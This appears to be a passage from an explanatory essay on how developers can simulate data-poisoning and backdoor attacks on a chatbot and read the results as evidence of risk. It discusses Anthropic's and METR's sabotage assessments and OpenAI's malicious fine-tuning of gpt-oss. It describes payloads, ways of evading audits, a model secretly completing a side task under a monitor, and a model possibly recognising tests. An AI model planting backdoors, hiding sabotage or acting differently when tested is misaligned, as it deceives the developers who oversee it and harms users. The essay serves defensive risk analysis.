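A filter can weaken an attack by removing poisoned examples, but it can also change which kinds of example remain. Suppose the company's filter leaves 30 of 80 poisoned conversations. The team could train some copies of the model on all 80, some on the 30 that remain, and some on 30 chosen at random from the 80. If the attack succeeds about equally often in the last two groups, the filter helps only by reducing the number of poisoned conversations. If the attack succeeds more often with the filtered 30 than with the random 30, the filter is letting through the more effective conversations, and the company would underestimate the danger if it looked only at how many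 the filter removed.

**Knowledge of the training process.** The team can give one simulated attacker the real model and settings, and another only what an outsider could find out. Both should have the same dose and number of attempts. The gap between their success rates measures the value of inside knowledge. It may be large for poisoned data, since the example sets that Muhamed and colleagues selected for one model often lost their advantage on others. It can also be small. Wang and colleagues didn't let their AI editors see examples of the task or run the network they were editing, and Astra's backdoors still worked on every triggered test input. But the editors had the weights, which an outsider usually wouldn't have.

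**Payload.** The team can plant several payloads at the same dose, from a fixed word to a recommendation that the model has to fit into each conversation. Difficult payloads may need far more poisoned data. Hu and colleagues tested a malicious command that apparently needed far more than gibberish did. Simple payloads can also be harmful. Zeng and colleagues point out that a command of a few tokens can download a program of any size, so an agent with broad permissions can do great damage after learning one short line. The company should test the simple payload too if its chatbot can run commands or approve payments.

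The simulation can also exaggerate the harm by counting a payload as soon as it appears in the output. A refund command has no effect if the payment system or a manager rejects it. The company can run the backdoored copy in a replica of the live system, with the usual permissions and approvals, and count how many dummy refunds go through. If the copy requests a refund in 60 of 200 conversations and the payment system stops 54 of them, the attack's success rate is 30 percent counting requests and 3 percent counting completed refunds. The company should report both rates, because someone may later loosen the payment rules.

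### The record of real attacks

Real attacks could show which of these assumptions matter most, but few are documented. Many incidents that people call AI backdoors are something else.

DeepSeek's R1, which apparently learned from text that Pliny the Liberator had left in public code repositories, is the closest case so far to a backdoor that an outsider planted in a widely used language model. Pliny publicised it, so it wasn't a covert attack for profit, and there was no copy of R1 trained without the text for comparison. The case is still useful evidence that an outsider may be able to get text through a real company's data collection.

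Most other cases are demonstrations, like Paxton-Fear's. In 2023, Mithril Security edited a language model to state a particular falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Zeng and colleagues report that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This shows that someone could publish a tampered model, but not that anyone relied on it. Microsoft has said it has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

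Microsoft distinguishes malicious model files from models that have learned hidden behaviour, and recommends malware scanning as the first defence against the files. Some of these files contain ordinary harmful code that can run on the user's computer even if the model's weights are normal. Counting infected files on a model-sharing site is therefore almost useless for estimating how many models have backdoors in their weights.

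The word "backdoor" can be confusing because in computer security it also means a program that gives an intruder continued access to a machine. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Detects "SesameOp" Backdoor Using OpenAI's API as a Stealth Command Channel* (2025) describes one such program, which used an OpenAI service to pass on the intruders' commands. Nobody had tampered with OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that attackers have begun to experiment with AI agents, though not at scale. This doesn't show that they are planting backdoors in AI models.

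A short list of known cases is less reassuring if few attacks become public. Suppose there were no known cases, and every successful attack had the same chance of becoming public. If that chance were one in two, we could be 95 percent confident that no more than four attacks had succeeded. If it were one in ten, that limit would rise to 28, and if it were one in a hundred, to 298. Nobody knows which rate is closest to the truth. The SesameOp intruders stayed in their victim's systems for several months before Microsoft found them, and investigators have far more experience with malware than with altered model weights.

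The thin record of real attacks is some evidence that conspicuous attacks on ordinary users are uncommon, but very weak evidence about attacks with a private trigger. If many companies' chatbots had started recommending a rival's product whenever customers named a certain kettle, someone would probably have noticed. But an accomplice who used a secret phrase to get one refund a month might never attract attention, and even if the company noticed, it might blame a software error.

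If criminals rarely plant backdoors, that may be because they prefer ransomware, which already makes them money, rather than because backdoors are hard to plant. Their preference could change as more companies let AI agents handle payments.

### Do simulations only measure the tester's imagination?

A sceptic could argue that a simulation measures only the attacks the tester thought of. For example, a company could have spent a year varying doses, triggers and training settings without learning that someone could backdoor its model by editing seven neurons, as in Lazarus. This was not an obvious idea for people to test. Zeng and colleagues credit the central insight to Claude Code, an AI coding agent, which they say discovered it autonomously in February 2026.

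The possibility of attacks that nobody has thought of is a strong objection to treating a failed simulation as proof of safety, or to adding up the results as if they covered every possible attack. It is a much weaker objection to a successful simulation, because the weakness it demonstrates is real regardless of what other attacks are possible.

Simulations can also help rank weaknesses and compare defences. Even without knowing every possible attack, the kettle company can learn that an engineer who can overwrite the finished chatbot is a bigger problem than a rival whose threads seldom reach the training data, and fix the bigger problem first. The ranking covers only the simulated attacks, though, so the company shouldn't spend its whole security budget on the one at the top.

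A comparison of defences is only as good as the variety of attacks used. In *Mithridates*, training settings chosen with an artificial task also gave some protection against realistic attacks, which suggests that a defence's advantage can carry over to attacks the tester didn't use to choose it. But AprielGuard, the screening model that Boisvert and colleagues tested, caught far more of the poisoned examples from one source than from another. A company that compared it with another filter using examples from only one source could easily choose the wrong one.

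To check a ranking, the kettle company could use three attacks to choose between two filters, then test both on six other attacks that it had set aside. If the filters were equally good, the chosen one would win all six comparisons less than 2 percent of the time. Winning all six would therefore be good evidence for that filter against attacks of these kinds, but no evidence about how it would perform against Lazarus, which bypasses the training data.

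The company can roughly estimate how many attacks its testers are missing with a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Two teams look for working attacks without talking to each other. Suppose the first finds 12, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first team found 60 percent of the second team's attacks. If it also found 60 percent of all working attacks, there would be about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so about four would remain.

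The true number of attacks is probably higher than the estimate. The method assumes the teams search independently and every attack is equally easy to find, but security researchers read the same papers and tend to try the same obvious ideas first. Both teams would also miss anything their instructions rule out. The company should let at least one team choose its own point of entry, and could have an AI agent suggest attacks to the other.

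## Reading the results as evidence of risk

After a simulation, the kettle company has to decide whether to release its chatbot and what to fix first. A result may be good evidence for one decision but nearly useless for the other.

### What each outcome supports

If the simulated employee plants the refund backdoor and the auditors pass the model, the company learns that someone with the engineer's access could backdoor the chatbot and that its checks could miss the backdoor. It can no longer treat a clean audit as a reason to trust a release that one engineer could have altered. Before the next release, it could require a second person to approve changes to the training data, or lower the alert threshold of 300 changes. The company also has less reason to trust earlier releases, which passed the same checks. But the result doesn't show that any of them has a backdoor, so withdrawing the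 chatbot on this evidence alone would be an overreaction.

If the auditors find the planted backdoor, that doesn't make the training process any harder to poison. It gives the company some evidence that one of its checks works, which helps it decide whether to make that check compulsory. A single detection is weak evidence, though, since it is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5 percent. Even a reliable check doesn't justify leaving the data store unprotected, because after detecting a backdoor the company would still have to find the poisoned data and retrain the model. That might take an afternoon for a fine-tuned chatbot and months for a large pretrained model.

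If the backdoor doesn't form at the permitted dose, the company has some evidence that the process resists this attacker, provided the attack worked at a much higher dose. The checks remain untested because they had no backdoor to find. This outcome mainly helps the company decide whether to spend more on simulating a stronger attacker or test another point of entry. It is rarely a good reason to remove a safeguard, because that safeguard may have made the attack fail.

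### The five parts of risk

For one attacker and one point of entry, the expected harm over a year is

chance of an attempt × chance of access × chance of planting × chance of escaping detection × harm.

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The table gives invented figures for the employee.

| Part of the risk | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer attempts the attack within a year | 1% | Judgment |
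| The engineer can change the data without anyone stopping it | 80% | A test of the access controls |
| The changes plant a working backdoor | 90% | Simulated attack |
| The backdoor escapes the checks | 10% | Blind audit of the planted backdoors |
| Harm if it does | $100,000 | Refund limits and past fraud |

Multiplying these gives an expected harm of $72 a year. The simulation estimates only the chances that the attacker it imitated will plant a backdoor and escape detection. The company would need different figures for the forum seller, and it has none for someone who edits the finished model. It should list that attack as unmeasured, because leaving it out would mean assuming its risk is zero.

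The $72 is not a reliable forecast. The expected harm would be about $7 if the true chance of an attempt were 0.1 percent, and $720 if the chance were 10 percent. More training runs would not narrow that range.

The simulation is more useful for comparing defences. Suppose letting the engineer run the checks in advance raises the chance of escaping detection from 10 to 80 percent. The expected harm is then eight times higher, whether attempts are rare or common. The company doesn't need to know how many engineers are dishonest to see the value of keeping that engineer away from the audit. This assumes that keeping the engineer away doesn't push the attacker towards another route.

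The planting and detection figures have to come from the same attack. Suppose one method plants a backdoor in 90 percent of attempts, and 10 percent of those backdoors escape detection. A subtler method plants one in 30 percent of attempts, and 80 percent of those escape. Their overall success rates are 9 and 24 percent, so a sensible attacker would choose the subtler method. Multiplying the better figure from each would give 72 percent, which neither method can achieve.

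Failure frequencies from a deliberate search can also mislead. Anthropic advises caution with the frequencies from its own audits because researchers aim them at interesting failures. A failure should change an estimate of real-world risk more if a similar situation could plausibly arise in actual use. Likewise, a 90 percent success rate in triggered tests doesn't mean that 90 percent of customers, or even one, will encounter the payload.

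### What a failed attack is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change a probability. Call the training process vulnerable if some attacker within the specification could plant a backdoor that meets the success threshold. Let *p* be the probability of this before the test, *s* the chance that the simulated attacker would beat a vulnerable process, and *f* the chance of a false success, perhaps because someone mixed up two model files. After a failed attack, the probability that the process is vulnerable is

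*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose the company starts at 50 percent and puts the chance of a false success at 2 percent.

| Chance that the attacker would beat a vulnerable process | Probability of vulnerability after a success | Probability of vulnerability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 45% |
| 60% | 97% | 29% |
| 90% | 98% | 9% |

A successful attack is strong evidence of vulnerability, whoever carries it out, because false successes are rare. How strongly a failed attack suggests safety depends almost entirely on how capable the attacker is. If the company would pay for a second data reviewer whenever the probability of vulnerability is above 25 percent, it should still pay after the weakest or the middling attacker fails, but not after the strongest one does.

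The result also depends on the starting probability, which is a judgment. A company that started at 80 percent would still be at 62 percent after a failure by the middling attacker, while one that started at 20 percent would fall to 9 percent. A company should report the result for several starting probabilities, so that readers with different views can find the one that matches theirs.

Past exercises can help estimate the attacker's strength. Suppose five of the company's earlier training processes were eventually beaten by someone, and this attacker beat three of them. That suggests a strength of 60 percent, but with only five cases it could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The probability that a process is vulnerable after the attacker fails to beat it could then be anywhere from 5 to nearly 50 percent. The strength estimate is probably also too high, because it leaves out vulnerable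 processes that nobody beat.

Repeating a failed attack adds less evidence than it seems to, because an attacker who uses the same method each time tends to fail for the same reason. Suppose the middling attacker's method works nine times out of ten on two-thirds of vulnerable processes and never works on the rest. It would still beat 60 percent of vulnerable processes on the first attempt, so one failure lowers the probability of vulnerability from 50 to 29 percent, as before. Two more failures lower it only to 25 percent, because the process may be one on which the method never works. If the attempts were independent, three failures would lower it to 6 percent.

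If a second attacker of the same strength tried an unrelated method and failed once, the probability that the process is vulnerable would fall from 29 to 14 percent. New seeds are worth running to measure how reliable a method is, but the next test of whether the process is vulnerable should go to someone with different ideas.

### What an alarm is worth

The company also has to interpret the results of its checks on models that it did not backdoor itself. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of planted backdoors and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of clean models, and that one model in 1,000 is backdoored. Among 100,000 models, the check flags 80 of the 100 backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, or about 1.6 percent, are correct.

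In a blind audit where half the models had backdoors, about 94 percent of the same check's alarms would be correct, because there would be far fewer clean models to flag by mistake. The company should therefore never quote an audit's share of correct alarms as if it applied to real releases.

An alarm still raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1 to 1.6 percent, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to accuse an engineer. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, an alarm from both would raise the probability to about 20 percent. The second alarm would add much less if both checks were reacting to the same unusual phrase.

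When the check raises no alarm, the probability that the model has a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,700. The lower figure assumes that real backdoors resemble the planted ones. If the check caught only 20 percent of real backdoors, a clean result would lower the probability only to one in 1,200. The starting figure of one in 1,000 is also an assumption, because nobody knows how many models have backdoors.

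### How Anthropic's risk reports treat poisoning

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, assesses whether the model might act on its own to undermine an organisation that uses it, for example by altering the results of safety research. It rates the risk of a resulting catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". The rating leaves out threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role, so it is not evidence that the risk of a criminal poisoning a model to commit fraud is low.

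Poisoned backdoors still matter to the assessment because they could make a model misbehave in rare situations. Anthropic expects them to be "especially difficult to catch". It assumes that the model may have some rare harmful behaviours that its tests have not found, and relies partly on monitoring to limit the damage.

One of the report's eight pathways to harm is that Opus 4.6 could poison the training data of a later Claude model. Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking this unlikely. The only one it calls strong is that it has seen essentially no sign that the model would want to. It rates its automatic filters and manual spot checks of training data as a moderate safeguard, and the prospect of better audits as a weak one. Most of the argument is therefore about whether the model would try. Anthropic has planted backdoors in a safety classifier, but none of its three reasons is a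 measurement of how often a simulated attacker poisoned a Claude model.

Anthropic has more evidence about detection, from models that its researchers made to misbehave. An automated audit identified 7 of 10 models that the researchers had instructed to behave oddly. It also rated four models from another study as less well aligned than their baselines. A brief manual review found worrying deception in all four and, to a lesser degree, in their baselines. Researchers had worked extensively to make the bad behaviour hard to find in only one of the exercises. As Anthropic describes the exercises, none involved behaviour hidden behind a secret trigger, so they are weak evidence about backdoors.

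Anthropic says its safeguards may be less effective against a competent human poisoner, who could plant detailed instructions for what the model should do and how its copies should coordinate. It adds that the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen. Government use is a particular concern because Anthropic sees little of it and so can't easily build realistic tests. It considers a successful backdoor attack there unlikely and has seen none, but is not confident it would catch one before deployment.

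METR, an outside evaluator, examined the argument using an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the overall rating but finds significant problems with the reasoning about poisoned training data. That reasoning depends on Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. METR doubts the tests are sensitive enough, because Opus 4.6 may recognise when it is being tested and because METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

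METR also questioned Anthropic's claim that ordinary training would probably outweigh the effect of very subtle poisoned data, because Anthropic had not explained its reasoning in the report. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report in March. Researchers could test the claim with simulated attacks that keep the number of subtle poisoned examples fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

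METR says it was more confident in the overall rating because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about misbehaviour that would appear in ordinary use, but it is very little evidence about backdoors, since users who don't know the trigger would see nothing wrong.

Two of METR's recommendations would help directly with backdoors. METR says Anthropic should attack its own review processes to see what they miss, and keep some tests off-limits to anyone trying to improve the results. METR's review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR says it made only one change because of Anthropic's publication check, rewording a minor point.

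Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers all of the company's models and adds risks from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons. It gives sabotage the same rating. It considers the likelihood and size of the harm, and separates the risk that Anthropic adds from the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. But its ratings are words, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in 1,000 or one in a million, or how much a failed backdoor test should change the rating.

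By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Real incidents can show that models sometimes attempt harmful actions, which a simulated poisoning attack cannot. In its August report, Anthropic rates deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate, low risk because it thinks such an attack would be hard to carry out unnoticed and few people would have a motive. A simulation could test the first reason but not the second.

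The August report also corrected Anthropic's February rating of its models' risk from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the February assessment had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback. Anthropic said that discovering this omission made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. The same omission could make a poisoning assessment unreliable, since contractors' feedback can become training data. A developer should list every route by which data reaches the model before deciding which to simulate.

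### OpenAI's simulated attack before an open release

OpenAI simulated an attacker to help decide whether to release gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. The company trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what someone could do with it after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

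The researchers specified an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it on biology problems with a web browser, and on hacking challenges with a coding environment.

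Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold for both dangers. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and below it on the others, and it performed worse than o3 overall. It was generally only slightly more capable in biology than other downloadable models. The researchers did not fine-tune those other models, so they acknowledge that the comparison understates what the others could do.

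The paper says these results "contributed to" the decision to release the model, but it doesn't claim to settle the level of risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold, even with OpenAI's own training methods.

The gpt-oss test resembles a failed backdoor attack because the attacker did not reach a stated threshold. The failure is fairly informative because OpenAI probably trains models better than most attackers could. Anthropic's evidence about hidden sabotage came from a weaker test. When Anthropic prompted Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main one, the model succeeded 18 percent of the time with a monitor reading its reasoning. Anthropic did not fine-tune the model for the task, and METR expects that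 more training could raise the score. METR also learned of faults in the experiment that probably made the score too high.

The comparison with backdoors has limits. Someone who misuses gpt-oss works on their own copy after release, so they are certain to have access and don't have to evade any check by the developer. A backdoor attacker has to get into the training process and then past the audit. OpenAI also can't recall downloaded weights, so later attackers can use better methods on the same model, whereas the kettle company could replace a compromised chatbot within days of finding the problem.

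OpenAI also took into account how much danger gpt-oss would add beyond the models already available. This comparison makes sense when an attacker can choose among several downloadable models. It would be a poor reason to accept a backdoor risk, because the kettle company's customers are no safer if a competitor's chatbot is equally easy to poison.

### What to disclose

To interpret a failure, a reader needs to know how hard the simulated attacker tried. The kettle company could put the essentials in a table like this one, again with invented results.

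| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An engineer who can rewrite 300 of 10,000 conversations and knows the checks |
| Model | The same base model and settings as the real chatbot, tested after compression |
| Effort | Three types of trigger, 40 sets of poisoned examples, 120 training runs |
| Planting | Threshold reached in 9 of 10 fresh runs of the best attack, and in none of 10 clean twins |
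| Test of the attack itself | Worked in 5 of 5 runs with 1,000 poisoned conversations |
| Detection | Auditors who did not know which models had backdoors flagged 9 of 10 backdoored models and 1 of 10 clean ones |
| Not tested | Edited weights, a poisoned base model, triggers based on conversation length |
| Judgments | A 1% yearly chance of an attempt, an 80% chance of access and $100,000 of harm |

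The company should give counts as well as percentages, and say which prompts and runs they cover. Tanveer (2026) warns that the attack score in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of attacks that edit a model's weights, is not "an empirical success rate", which would need an explicit set of model outputs and a denominator. The paper's conceptual measure of vulnerability is likewise not a calibrated probability that anyone will exploit the model, and its scanner's verdicts are not safety certificates. A risk estimate should never present an attack score of 0.6 as a 60 percent chance of planting a backdoor.

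The kettle company can withhold details that would help attackers more than readers, such as its triggers, poisoned examples and filter settings, while showing them to an outside reviewer. Wallace and colleagues similarly describe their training only in general terms and did not release the fine-tuned weights. Anthropic gave METR the passages it had removed from the public Opus 4.6 report, and METR judged the removals reasonable. The kettle company should also say who reviewed its results and whether it could have blocked the review.

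### When to test again

A result stops applying when one of its assumptions changes, but the company doesn't always have to repeat the whole simulation.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new data source, or new people who can edit the data | The estimate of access and dose, then the attack if the possible dose has risen |
| A new base model or different training settings | The attack, starting with low doses, then the audit |
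| A new or altered check | The audit, using rebuilt copies of the backdoored models |
| A stronger published attack, or a leak of how the checks work | The attack or the audit, with the attacker's new method or knowledge |
| New permissions for the chatbot | The estimate of harm, and the attack if new payloads are possible |

Anthropic lists similar conditions for its Opus 4.6 assessment. For example, broad use of a newly fine-tuned model would put the assessment in doubt, and Anthropic suggests partly repeating the audit as one response. A study showing that such a model could get past the full set of audit methods would cast doubt on the methods themselves. The first condition does not apply to very small "patch" runs that use less than 5 percent of the original fine-tuning compute, if Anthropic has good reason to expect no substantial change in the behaviours of interest.

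That exception may be sensible for gradual changes in a model's behaviour, but the size of a training run is a poor guide to the risk of poisoning. Suppose the kettle company updates its chatbot with 400 new conversations, about 4 percent of the number used in the original fine-tuning. An attacker could hide 80 poisoned conversations among them, and in the company's invented results 80 were enough to plant the rival's backdoor every time. Nothing in Souly and colleagues' results suggests that a smaller set of clean conversations would offer more protection. The company should therefore find out who could have altered the 400 conversations before it skips a test, however short the training run.
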